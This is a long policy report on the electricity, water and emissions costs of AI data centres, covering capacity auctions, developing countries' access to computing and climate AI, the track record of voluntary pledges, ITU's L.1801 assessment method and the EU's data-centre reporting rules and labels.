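**Company promises** have been less effective so far. On 4 March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centres' need for power and infrastructure. Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay for its own substation, but when its demand raises the auction price, every customer pays more, and the company has no way to refund them.

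He wants data centres to bring their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts. Other customers would no longer pay for the industry's growth or for errors in forecasting it. PJM has adopted part of the idea and asked the federal regulator to approve an extra "backstop" auction to fill the shortage. PJM says the plan will work only if states protect their retail customers from having costs shifted onto them, according to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026). In November, consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone December's main auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They said that holding the auction as planned could cost consumers billions, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026).

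**Flexible operation**, in which data centres use less power during the grid's few busiest hours, would greatly reduce the new generating capacity they need. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25% over the year. The estimate covers only generating capacity, so local power lines could still be too small.

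PJM's board has also proposed cutting off data centres when power is short, as Howland (2026) describes in *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*. A data centre could respond by delaying some of its work, using batteries or starting its diesel generators. Running the generators would prevent blackouts elsewhere but pollute the air nearby.

Ireland has gone furthest in combining these ideas. Under a policy its regulator published in December 2025, new large data centres must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can meet their demand. After a six-year transition, they must also cover 80% of their yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable power. This is a binding version of Stiell's demand for new generation. But the 80% is a yearly total, so the solar farm that covers only 25% of a data centre's hours would satisfy the requirement.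 Many of the generators will also probably burn gas.

### Local opposition

Concerns about bills and water are already stopping projects. Morningstar DBRS, a credit rating agency, warned in July 2026 that opposition was growing across the United States and that developers had cancelled some major projects. It said new taxes, restrictions and moratoriums could make data centres a riskier investment. Campaigners may therefore be able to raise the industry's borrowing costs even where they lose the planning dispute.

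In Ireland, Friends of the Earth is appealing against Kildare County Council's decision to allow a data centre in Naas. The group estimates that the data centre would triple the county's electricity use, according to *Ireland's data centre energy drain*, a campaigners' opinion piece in The Journal.

Developers can usually do more about water than about bills. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, in the Arizona desert, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its water use. The developer kept the site, which was outside the city, and switched to a design that needs little water but more electricity. In Horndal, Sweden, where residents had worried about a nearby lake, Google began building an air-cooled data centre in June 2026. Changing a data centre's cooling would not similarly reduce its effect on PJM's capacity price. If residents oppose a data centre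 because of their bills, the price may still go up even if the developer builds it in the next state.

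## Whether developing countries will share in the benefits

Most disputes over data centres' water use and effect on bills come from places with many data centres, and few of those places are poor. Developing countries more often have too little AI that suits their needs, yet the industry's emissions warm them as much as other countries. Stiell said in Antalya that the energy transition "already risks moving at two speeds" and that AI must help close the gap.

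Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but attracts only about 2% of clean energy investment, according to the IEA. One large cause is the cost of borrowing. Suppose the owner of a solar farm borrows its full $100 million cost for 20 years. At 5% interest, the owner pays $8 million a year. At 12%, a rate more typical of a poor country, the owner pays $13.4 million, so the electricity has to cost about two-thirds more. AI that forecasts the weather and adjusts the panels might raise output by 5%, which would cut the cost per unit of electricity by slightly less than 5%.

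AI therefore can't do much about the cost of capital. It could do more to help countries adapt to a hotter climate, because a good flood forecast is useful even to a country that can't borrow cheaply.

### Small grants and pilot projects

Stiell named finance as a barrier, along with computing capacity and reliable data. Grants for climate AI are small. In April, the non-profit Climate Change AI (2026) awarded $1.7 million to 12 projects, chosen from more than 400 submissions by institutions in 78 countries. The average grant was about $140,000, and around 3% of submissions were funded.

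The UN's technical help is also small in scale. *Update on the Implementation of the Joint Work Programme*, by Kim and Rudloff, describes four example projects. Digital energy audits of buildings in Mali and a better wildfire information system in North Macedonia were under way. A weather data platform for Tajikistan and a pilot to reduce water losses in Tocopilla, Chile, were in preparation.

Saiful Adib bin Abdul Munaff, the acting head of the Malaysian Green Technology and Climate Change Corporation, said many environmental projects succeed as pilots but are difficult to expand, according to Xinhua's *COP31 delegates call for urgent climate finance, justice for developing nations* (2026). He favours combining government grants with money from private investors, insurers and crowdsourcing.

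Companies could sell software that saves a factory electricity, because the factory will pay for it. Flood warnings are harder to sell, since anyone who gets one will tell the neighbours. If warning 100,000 villagers costs $300,000 a year, the service costs $3 a head and may be worth far more. But governments or donors have to pay for it, and keep paying after the pilot ends.

### Who has the chips

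The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China 15%. Its list covered only a fraction of the world's total, so the shares are rough. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Electricity use by data centres of all kinds is less concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for 70% of it in 2025, according to the IEA.

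The shortage of computing power affects people who already have AI skills. The UN Development Programme reported in 2024 that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists had the computing power they needed, citing a survey by Zindi, an African data science platform. Many others relied on free online services that limit how long a program can run.

How much this matters depends on what people want to build. Most useful climate tools are small. A team that needs 1,000 hours on a leading chip can rent one abroad for around $3 an hour, or about $3,000 of a $140,000 grant. But training a large language model for East African languages would cost more than $4 million if it took 1,000 chips two months. That is over twice what Climate Change AI awarded to all 12 projects.

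Renting also leaves someone else in control. The UNFCCC Technology Executive Committee's *Revised draft technical paper on AI for climate action* (2025) notes that data centres in richer countries do much of the AI processing for the poorest countries and small island states. It also cites research suggesting that some kinds of AI tend towards a natural monopoly. Developing a model is expensive, but serving one more customer is cheap, so the largest company can undercut newcomers. That company has little reason to build tools for customers who can't pay much, such as farmers in remote villages.

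Some governments are trying to provide computing capacity themselves. By late 2025, India had made about 38,000 AI chips available to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025, few of which could afford a similar scheme alone, proposed a $60 billion AI fund with money from public, private and charitable sources.

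### Too few weather stations

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, asks countries to have at least one weather station roughly every 200 kilometres, reporting every hour. Tanzania would need only about 22. Even so, the WMO found in the early 2020s that the poorest countries and small island states were together sharing less than a tenth of the basic observations required. Africa also had just 37 weather radars, while Europe, about a third of Africa's size, had 345.

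This problem also affects AI forecasting. Developers usually train a weather model on a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a conventional physics model. Where there are few stations, the reconstruction relies more on satellites and the physics model's estimates, and the AI model learns any errors in them. Each new forecast also starts from a less precise estimate of current weather, and nobody can easily check afterwards whether it rained in a particular valley.

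Researchers can sometimes work around the gap. The committee's draft describes EMPIRIC_AI, a project for Pacific countries such as Fiji, Tonga and Vanuatu. Many of their islands are too small to appear properly in global climate models, and only about ten tropical cyclones form in the South Pacific each year, so there are few past storms to learn from. The researchers use a statistical model to generate thousands of realistic cyclone tracks, and an AI model estimates the wind and rain at individual hospitals. Health officials can use the results to decide which hospitals to strengthen or move. The estimates' accuracy depends on how well the simulated storms resemble real ones.

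Mohammad Nurunnabi, who holds a UNESCO chair in education for sustainable development, told Xinhua that many countries also don't submit the national statistics needed to track their climate projects. Better AI won't help if a ministry lacks basic records, such as which farms flooded last year.

Developing countries also have few people who can use the data. According to a Microsoft case study in the committee's draft, richer countries have about five data scientists for every one in developing countries. Since developing countries have roughly five times as many people, richer countries have about 25 times as many data scientists per person.

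### What the UN's technology committee recommends

The Technology Executive Committee published its final technical paper in July 2025. According to UNFCCC's *AI and Climate Action* (2025), the committee found that unreliable internet connections, too little computing power and a shortage of skills were holding developing countries back. It made six recommendations:

- invest in digital infrastructure and train local experts;
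- collect more climate data and make it open;
- strengthen the governance of AI under the UNFCCC, with rules on transparency and fairness;
- design AI systems that don't worsen gender bias and social inequality;
- use AI that needs less energy and water;
- cooperate more closely across governments, UN agencies, companies and researchers.

A shorter policy brief followed in 2026. In April the committee considered a draft and agreed to finalise it after incorporating members' comments. *Opportunities, Risks, and Challenges of Artificial Intelligence for Climate Action* (Schmidt, 2026) presented that draft, which was more specific about local control. It recommended open-source AI suited to the task, local research and innovation hubs, and the use of traditional and indigenous knowledge in data and models. It also urged countries to include AI in their climate strategies.

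That last point could help countries get funding, because climate funds generally support projects that fit a country's own priorities. According to an analysis of 169 national climate plans, 57 developing countries had mentioned digital technologies in their plans by February 2024, but only five had referred directly to AI. Those numbers predate the latest round of plans.

The UNFCCC Technology Executive Committee has also produced a practical guide, based partly on a survey of more than 300 people and interviews with 11 experts, which its *Digital Technologies* summarises. The guide recommends regional or national computing centres, projects that communities help to design, and long-term finance. According to the guide, countries without local expertise, data and powerful computers may come to rely on outside providers and lose control over their digital systems.

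The advice is sensible, and the preference for small open models fits the evidence that most useful climate AI needs little computing. A university can download an open model for free and keep using it even if the supplier raises its prices or leaves the country. But somebody still has to pay for the weather stations and staff, and Schmidt's presentation included no budget or list of who should contribute.

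### CLIMAID, flood warnings and the monsoon

Upendo Ernest Lyimo of Tanzania developed CLIMAID, which won the UN's AI for Climate Action Award this year. It combines AI with satellite information and local data to help people assess and plan for climate risks, IANS reported. A district could use such a tool, for example, to choose which of two clinic sites is less likely to flood. Stiell said the project showed why developing countries must have a role in shaping AI.

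IANS does not report how many people use CLIMAID or how accurate its assessments are. The award is hard to win and is some evidence of a promising idea. Kim and Rudloff count more than 600 submissions from 110 countries for the 2025 contest, which Alisa Luangrath of Laos won with a system for farming and irrigation. But winning does not show that either tool has protected anyone's home or harvest.

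Google's flood forecasts have a much longer record. Its researchers trained a model on data from 5,680 river gauges and tested it on rivers whose gauge data they had left out of training, which reasonably approximates conditions in a country with few gauges. Nearing and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that the model's forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. Google later said its service covered areas home to 700 million people in 100 countries.

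That figure counts people who live where forecasts exist, but many of them may never see one. A warning also has to be in a language people understand and tell them where to go. Local firms may be better at this. Naxa, a Nepali start-up, combines hazard data with residents' knowledge and prepares messages in several languages for hard-to-reach places. UNICEF's *Top 5 promising climate tech start-ups in emerging economies revealed* lists Naxa among the ventures chosen for mentoring, along with ClimatrixAI of Nigeria, which predicts floods and heatwaves for governments, insurers and city planners.

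**Forecasts for farmers** have reached more people directly. William Karatibu, who grows beans and maize in Tanzania, learned from his parents to predict rain from ants, clouds and wind. In Climate KIC's *Smarter skies* (2025), he describes following their methods but says the rains now come late or not at all. Most farmers in India depend on the monsoon, and planting before it really arrives can kill the seedlings.

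In 2025, India's agriculture ministry texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts correctly predicted that the rains would pause for several weeks on their way north. The ministry said that between 31% and 52% of farmers in phone surveys in two states reported changing their planting plans.

An earlier trial gives better evidence that farmers act on such forecasts than a government survey does, because people sometimes tell surveyors what they think the surveyors want to hear. In 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, Burlig and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group a long-range forecast. Farmers who learned that the monsoon would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who got good news spent more on their crops. The forecast came from an older statistical method, so the result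 shows the value of a good forecast, whether or not AI produced it.

India also had a large weather service with more than a century of rainfall records, and the ministry already had the farmers' phone numbers. Many poorer countries lack these advantages, so an accuracy score from India may be a poor guide to accuracy in Mali. IISD's *Maximizing emerging trends in locally led AI solutions for climate action* recommends testing AI tools against benchmarks that local users help to create. A farmer, for example, might care only whether the forecast gets the planting week right.

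### What COP31 offered

The pledge's fourth area promises support with money, computing capacity, data and training. In COP31's text, signatories recognise that access to all of these "is essential if all countries are to use AI for climate action", so the sponsors agree with Stiell about the barriers. But ITU's launch announcement did not specify any amount of money or computing time for developing countries.

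Kacır, the Turkish technology minister, didn't name any either. He said the pledge encourages stronger international cooperation to make AI more accessible to developing countries, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). Some of the 271 commitments he announced may include training or computing capacity, since both are options for signatories. A stocktake could add these up if signatories said how many people they would train and how many chips they would share.

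Other governments have specified amounts when making similar promises. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa. The UAE could also fail to keep its promise, but African governments can ask a year later how much of the money it has spent.

Global Issues reported a $10 billion climate initiative for emerging markets at COP31, which might finance projects such as solar farms but was not a fund for AI. AI tools have to compete with sea walls and wells for adaptation funding. Global Issues also reported Guterres's warning that even tripling this funding for vulnerable countries would cover less than a third of their needs.

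Stiell said in his statement of 3 December that Parties had reinforced the role of grants and very cheap loans in paying for adaptation in particularly vulnerable countries during the negotiations. They also set up a platform to help the poorest countries carry out their adaptation plans. Both decisions could eventually lead to funding for flood warnings if governments ask for them, but neither guarantees that those governments will get the money.

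Tanzania reached one small AI agreement in Antalya. On 17 November, its National Carbon Monitoring Centre and Evercity, a climate finance platform, agreed to test AI on a single reforestation project. The software will turn maps and field measurements into a draft application to Verra, which certifies carbon credits (Williams, 2026, *Tanzania to pilot AI that turns maps and field data into draft*). Investors could then trace the expected credits back to the original records. If the test works, Tanzania might earn money from its forests with less paperwork, though a well-written application doesn't prove that the trees will survive.

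Stiell acknowledged that many developing countries had struggled to engage with the Action Agenda and called for better access to finance so that pledges could lead to action, Eco-Business reported. Small delegations are probably part of the difficulty. A country with six delegates has to follow the formal negotiations first, because those decisions apply to it, and may have nobody left to study a voluntary text on AI. Rich countries and large organisations can send specialists to both, so they have more influence over the content of voluntary initiatives.

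### The risk of hosting without owning

Developing countries could also benefit from AI by hosting data centres. Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, announced in 2024 that they would build one powered by geothermal energy at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley. The first phase would draw 100 megawatts, and the companies planned to expand the site to a gigawatt eventually. Kenya's peak demand is around 2.4 gigawatts, so the full site could draw the equivalent of over 40% of that.

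Such a project could still be good for Kenya, because a large, reliable customer can make it possible to finance geothermal wells that nobody would otherwise drill. But if the data centre takes power from existing plants, the country may have to burn more fuel for everyone else, or wait longer to connect people without electricity.

A host country may earn less from an AI data centre than the size of the investment suggests. Much of the money goes on imported chips, the profits go to the owner, and a finished site often employs a few hundred people or fewer. The country keeps mainly wages, payments for land and electricity, and taxes, and governments often give up some of the taxes to attract the project. Cruz, of the Brazilian consumer institute Idec, had criticised companies for seeking both tax breaks and weak environmental rules.

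Brazil's government, by contrast, sees the country's mostly renewable electricity as a way to earn money from the AI boom. In September 2025 it drew up tax breaks for companies that use clean or renewable power, keep water use very low, invest in Brazilian research and offer at least 10% of their computing capacity to the domestic market. On a 100-megawatt site, that 10% would be 10 megawatts, or roughly 5,000 leading chips. Brazilian users would still pay for this capacity, but they would not have to compete with foreign customers for it.

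Conditions like these are probably the best protection a host country has, but it has to set them before construction begins, because afterward the company can still threaten to put its next building elsewhere. Brazil has a large market and plenty of clean power to bargain with, while a small country with an unreliable grid has much less bargaining power.

The committee's draft also warns that data from developing countries could be used in algorithms that mainly benefit companies and economies elsewhere. For instance, a foreign firm might use a country's free rainfall records to build a crop insurance model, then sell the insurance to that country's farmers. The farmers could still benefit, but the country would earn little from measurements it had paid for. Microsoft reported that when it discussed expanding its climate work in Kenya, people there wanted African researchers to lead the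 projects and do the work in Africa.

In the UN talks, too, developing countries have asked for more than access. They expect the UN's technology bodies to move from discussing policy to putting technology into use, according to a Third World Network (TWN) paper on last year's Belém technology programme. The paper drew on proposals from the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries.

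For countries such as Bangladesh, the more urgent dispute is about who pays for climate damage. Bangladesh's environment minister, Abdul Awal Mintoo, told Xinhua that river erosion, coastal flooding and salt water were causing great suffering. The UN University's estimate for all data centres in 2025 comes to less than half a percent of world emissions, so AI's part in this is still small. Mintoo wanted rich countries to deliver at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, and complained that paying was "not obligatory on anybody".

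## Whether a voluntary pledge can change what companies do

The Antalya AI Pledge isn't binding either. Its sponsors think it will build momentum, while its critics think companies will use it as cover. The pledge is only weeks old, so the evidence has to come from similar, older pledges.

### The declaration from Baku

The closest precedent for the AI pledge is the COP29 Declaration on Green Digital Action of November 2024. Days before its launch, Lamanauskas and Arpadarai (2024) promised in *UN hopes tech will answer call to address its climate impact* that the declaration would be more than "a mere statement of intent". Lamanauskas is the ITU official who defended the AI pledge two years later, and Arpadarai worked for the COP29 presidency's climate campaign. They wanted a public database to track all of the technology industry's emissions, and wanted the industry to cut them in line with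 scientific targets.

No public database is yet complete enough to do that. This April, IEA analysts still had to work out Amazon's electricity use from its water figures. There has been no visible effect on emissions either, and Google's data centres used 38% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

The declaration may still have achieved something, since nobody knows what companies would have done without it. But only ten of its 75 countries backed the Antalya pledge at its launch, which counts against the argument that one digital pledge builds momentum for the next.

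### Five years of the Global Methane Pledge

The Global Methane Pledge is a better test because it is older and has a numerical target. Around 100 governments launched it at COP26 in 2021, and 159 countries and the European Commission have now joined. They promise to take voluntary action towards cutting global methane emissions to at least 30% below 2020 levels by 2030.

The latest UN assessment is the *Global Methane Status Report 2025* from the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, a partnership linked to the UN Environment Programme. IIASA's *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (2026) describes an update by the same modelling team.

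| Scenario | World methane emissions in 2030, compared with 2020 |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast when governments negotiated the pledge | 9% higher |
| Current laws | 5% higher |
| Governments carry out all their plans | 8% lower (CCAC) or at best 11% lower (IIASA) |
| All measures available at relatively low cost | 22% lower |
| The pledge's goal | 30% lower |

The forecast under current laws is 14 million tonnes lower than the one from 2021. Reaching the goal would take a reduction of about 137 million tonnes from the 2021 forecast, so the drop so far is about a tenth of what is needed. CCAC attributes it to new waste rules in Europe and North America and to slow growth in natural gas markets. The pledge probably had little to do with the slow growth in gas markets, at least.

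The sponsors of the AI pledge could point instead to national climate plans. By June 2025, 127 countries had included measures against methane in theirs, up from 92 before 2020, and CCAC credits the methane pledge with spurring action. This is progress, but so far it is mostly in plans.

Hoppe and Scheewel (2026), in *Global Methane Pledge*, a review for the NewClimate Institute, looked for a difference between countries that had joined and countries that had not. They found no evidence that signatories do better. Between 2020 and 2024, emissions rose in nine of the ten signatories they chart and in seven of the ten non-signatories. Ten countries on each side are too few to show that joining made matters worse, but nothing here suggests that it helped. (Türkiye, which sponsored the AI pledge, is one of the non-signatories.)

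### Nigeria and Australia

Hoppe and Scheewel's two case studies support opposite answers. When Australia joined the Global Methane Pledge in 2022, its government stressed that the commitment was non-binding and ruled out laws, taxes or levies to cut emissions from livestock, although agriculture causes half of the country's methane. It expects emissions to fall by only 1.5% between 2020 and 2030. This looks like the cover for inaction that critics of the AI pledge describe, though Australian ministers might well have refused to tax cattle anyway.

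Nigeria already had several methane policies when it joined the Global Methane Pledge in 2021. Its national plan aimed for a 60% cut in oil and gas methane by 2031, and it later introduced regulations. Hoppe and Scheewel think the pledge reinforced this effort. They can't say whether emissions have fallen as a result, because Nigeria's data are too poor.

So a pledge seems to help governments that already want to act, and to let others sign without acting. Nigeria also had its own target and rules to support it. The methane pledge's 160 signatories share its 30% target, so no single government can miss it. Funding is also short. Spending on methane cuts averaged $13.7 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, while CCAC estimates that the full set of technical measures would cost $127 billion a year by 2030.

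The AI pledge's sponsors have their best precedent in the oil and gas industry, where two voluntary programmes now cover 40 to 45% of world output, more than double their share a few years ago. Through one of them, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, companies learned to measure leaks at each site. The EU drew on the partnership's methods when it wrote a binding methane law in 2024, which will also apply to imported fuel. But the companies had agreed on a precise method by then, and even the Climate and Clean Air Coalition (CCAC) now calls for a move from "fragmented voluntary efforts" to action that governments can enforce.

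Unlike the methane pledge, the Antalya text has no numerical target, starting year or budget. The pollution it covers is also harder to check from outside. A satellite can spot a large methane leak whether or not the operator admits to it. According to Eco-Business' *UNEP, partners ramp up efforts to address major methane leaks*, the UN Environment Programme wants countries to respond to 80% of alerts about such leaks by 2030, up from the 12% that Guterres reported. A satellite picture of a data centre can show how many cooling units are on the roof, and so roughly how big the site is, but not how much electricity the site used last month or what the chips were doing.

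### How a stocktake could measure progress

Signatories and commitments are the easiest things to count at a yearly stocktake, but those counts are the least useful for tracking emissions. The share of energy that is clean is a better measure, but it can mislead because it can rise without any company changing its energy use. Suppose the signatories' data centres use 10 terawatt-hours a year, 40% of it clean. If a new company joins with another 10 terawatt-hours, 80% of it clean, the group's share rises to 60%.

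Grids are also getting cleaner without the pledge. Based on the IEA's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre running on the world's average power mix would emit about a fifth less in 2030 than in 2024. A signatory may therefore report a 20% fall in emissions per kilowatt-hour only because its grid got cleaner.

A useful stocktake would use 2025 as the baseline year and collect each signatory's total electricity use and location-based emissions. It would then compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, as Hoppe and Scheewel did for countries. Alibaba is the only big technology company on the list, so there is not much to learn from that comparison yet.

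### What the ITU's guideline counts

The pledge refers signatories to L.1801 for methods. The ITU wrote L.1801 jointly with ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, and approved it in February 2026. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) has equivalent technical content. An ITU listing of members supporting the work on L.1801 includes Nokia, Orange, ZTE and three large Chinese state companies, but none of the big American AI companies.

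The method is life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. An analyst first defines the product, which could be a chatbot, a phone with AI features or a fridge that uses AI to control its cooling. For the fridge, the AI counts only if the study covers the mode that uses it.

Next the analyst chooses a unit of output so that two systems can be compared fairly. For text, ETSI suggests counting the tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, in the question, the answer and the model's intermediate reasoning. This unit leaves out quality. The analyst should add it, though ETSI admits it is hard to define for text. Without a measure of quality, a model that gives a short wrong answer looks greener than one that gives a long correct answer.

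The analyst then collects data for four stages:

| Stage | What it includes | Data needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw materials | Mining and processing for chips and servers | Suppliers' figures on metals, plastics and transport |
| Production | Making the hardware; designing, training and testing the model | Hours of chip time, average power, electricity for early trials |
| Use | Answering requests, retraining, cooling, storing and sending data | Requests per hour, how busy the chips are, electricity, water |
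| End of life | Scrapping hardware, deleting or archiving data | Weight of equipment by what happens to it |

ETSI prefers market-based figures for converting electricity use into emissions, and accepts location-based ones when market-based figures are unavailable. The choice makes a large difference, since Microsoft's market-based figure is less than a thirtieth of its location-based one. Market-based figures are a strange choice for a pledge meant to show whether AI's pollution is rising. But the analyst must state which emission factors the study used, so a reader with the electricity figures and locations could recalculate the emissions.

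Training emissions are the hardest to divide among requests. The guideline spreads them over the estimated number of requests a large model will answer and the other models that developers build from it. Suppose training emits 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the company expects 100 billion requests, it would assign 0.1 grams to each. If the model answers only 10 billion, the figure should have been 1 gram. For comparison, generating the electricity for Google's median prompt emits about 0.1 grams on the world's average power mix. The company's estimate of future demand could therefore affect the result more than anything it has measured.

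L.1801 requires an assessment to cover only one environmental effect, climate change. It recommends covering water, land and minerals but leaves that to the analyst, so a company could comply and still publish nothing about water, even though both Stiell and Guterres asked for that information. The final report must give the energy used for training and for answering requests separately, and must declare full or partial compliance.

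L.1801 also covers the effects of using AI, such as fuel saved on a delivery route. Its rules for these effects are stricter than usual industry practice. The analyst must compare the AI with a credible, up-to-date alternative, observe what users did before they had it, justify the choice of cases to rule out cherry-picking, and look for rebound effects. Few of the 154 claims Joshi reviewed would pass. A related ITU standard approved in March, L.1520, covers the emissions digital technology can save in other industries. CADE's *ITU adopts new standard on measuring ICT impact on climate goals* describes L.1520 as guidance, not a compliance tool.

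The biggest limitation of L.1801 for the pledge is that it applies only to a single AI system. ETSI directs organisations to other standards for their own footprints, and ITU's summary says that adding up AI's impact nationally or internationally is outside L.1801's scope. The pledge asks its signatories, which are countries and organisations, to take stock of collective progress, but L.1801 would not give them a total to report even if they all applied it perfectly.

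### What nobody can measure without disclosure

An outsider can run an openly available model on a rented chip and measure how much electricity one request uses. For a closed model such as ChatGPT, only the company knows how much energy training took, how many requests it receives each day, how long the model reasons over them and which data centre handles them. ETSI warns that assessments become very complex when several agents work together.

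Under L.1801, analysts can use databases, published literature and estimates when measurements are missing. This allows a study to proceed, but its results then rest partly on existing literature. ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025) found that existing assessments widely rely on indirect estimates of energy use and treat the stages of an AI system's life cycle inconsistently. The Sustainable AI Coalition's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* also lists the lack of robust data among the main obstacles. Companies have to publish the missing data, either voluntarily or because a government requires it, since a better formula can't supply it.

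### Europe's reporting law

The EU has gone furthest in trying. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive, operators must report on the electricity, water, renewable energy and waste heat of every data centre whose computers can draw at least 500 kilowatts, roughly the demand of 500 leading AI chips. The first reports were due in September 2024, and DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* gives 15 May as the annual deadline since then.

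Many data centre operators don't report the data that EU law requires. Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres* found earlier that only about a third had submitted complete data. This year half of the roughly 770 data centres that had to report did so, according to an unnamed Commission official cited by Mereu (2026) in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. A voluntary request is unlikely to do better than a law backed by courts and regulators.

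The public also sees little of the data that does get reported. The European Commission's online dashboard shows only aggregated figures, so a town cannot use it to find out how much water a nearby data centre uses. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), journalists asked for the full data in all 27 member states and met what they call "a wall of silence". The Netherlands is one of the more open countries, but of 186 large data centres there, only 44 had published their electricity use and 47 their water use by late 2025, according to The News International's *Are Europe's data centres hiding their water use?* (2026).

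The journalists have taken the matter to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information (Lighthouse Reports, *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, 2026). The committee can find that the EU broke the treaty but can't force it to release anything. Meanwhile, others have gone back to making their own estimates. On 3 December, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) published energy, water and emissions estimates for thousands of European projects in *Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*.

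### Labels and minimum standards

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed to give each of these data centres a label from A to G, like the one on a fridge, covering energy, water, reuse of waste heat, clean generation and flexibility towards the grid. Parliament and the member states had two months to object. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027, with a review by the end of 2028.

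A label would at least make some information about each site public. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* notes that the rules set no minimum performance, but says the label will probably affect things like access to green finance. If a bank offers cheaper loans to data centres rated A or B, a poor rating could cost an owner millions. That would change behaviour more reliably than signing the Antalya pledge, provided the rating is accurate. Mereu notes that operators can improve their ratings with certificates matched over a whole year, so a site that runs on gas every night could still get a good rating.

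The Commission is also working on minimum standards. Existing data centres would have to bring their overhead ratio for cooling and other equipment below 1.5 by 2030. New ones would have to be designed for a ratio below 1.3 and achieve one below 1.4 within three years of opening. The worldwide average was already 1.38 in 2025, according to the IEA, and the Netherlands requires 1.2 for new sites, so these limits would mainly affect old or badly run data centres.

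The proposed water limit is tougher, at 0.4 litres per kilowatt-hour by 2030. That is about a quarter of what a site cooled entirely by evaporation uses. Data centres would also have to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030, the same date Guterres chose, but this requirement too might allow yearly certificates.

None of this is law yet. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), the public consultation runs until 14 December and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it.

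### Other laws and limits on connections

Some governments have acted on their own. Germany's 2023 Energy Efficiency Act, as passed, applied to data centres from 300 kilowatts and required an overhead ratio of 1.2 for those opening from July 2026. California passed a law the same year that requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state to disclose their emissions. Business groups challenged it in court. The law would cover nearly every large AI company, including those that ignored the pledge, but it requires only company totals, not the electricity or water use of each site. In October 2025 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use.

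Limits on grid connections are harder to ignore than reporting commitments, because a data centre that relies on the grid can't run without a connection. Dublin's moratorium and Alberta's temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts both took effect without anyone having to trust a company's figures. But developers can get around such limits by building a gas plant on site or moving to another country.

| Route | Who it covers | Where it stands | Main gap |
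| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU reporting rules | Data centres of 500 kW or more | In force; half reported this year | The public gets totals, with nothing on single sites |
| EU label | The same data centres | Proposed in September 2026 | Yearly certificates can hide fossil power |
| EU minimum standards | Data centres in the EU | Proposal due in spring 2027 | No limit on total electricity use |
| California's emissions law | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Passed in 2023, then challenged in court | No figures for each site |
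| Ireland's connection policy | New large data centres | Published in December 2025 | Existing sites escape it; gas backup remains likely |

Whether a government signed the Antalya pledge is a poor guide to what it requires of companies. The EU did not sign but has the most detailed rules on this list, while Türkiye sponsored the pledge and has set itself a clean energy target well below the EU's proposed standard. The pledge has not discouraged lawmaking in Europe, as critics feared it would, and the Commission proposed its label eight weeks before the launch. The risk is greater in countries that have no rules and want an excuse not to write any.

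### From Nairobi to Addis Ababa

In December 2025, before the Antalya summit, the UN Environment Assembly, to which every UN member state belongs, met in Nairobi and adopted a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI systems. COP31's text cites it in a footnote, together with UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and a 2022 ITU resolution on digital technology and climate change. None of the three binds companies. But the Assembly's resolution has much wider backing than the pledge, so a government that wants to propose common reporting could start from a text that other governments have already accepted.

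The pledge's next fixed date is COP32 in Addis Ababa at the end of 2027, when signatories will hold their first stocktake. They can make it strict without the consent of all UNFCCC Parties. A group of signatories could agree on a starting year and publish their own electricity, water and emissions figures before the conference. If they wait until the conference to start, they will probably spend the first stocktake discussing methods and have no results until 2028, when only two more conferences will remain in the series.

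Stiell also named Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. The group includes the United States and China, where the industry uses most of its electricity, and hardly any of the pledge's signatories have comparable weight. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It listed human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use as subjects, but not energy or climate.

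A G20 member could still ask for disclosure to include electricity and water use. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States would have to accept a climate clause in an AI agreement. An argument based on the cost of power might be more likely to win US support, because American voters are already angry about their power bills and grid operators need much the same figures as climate analysts.
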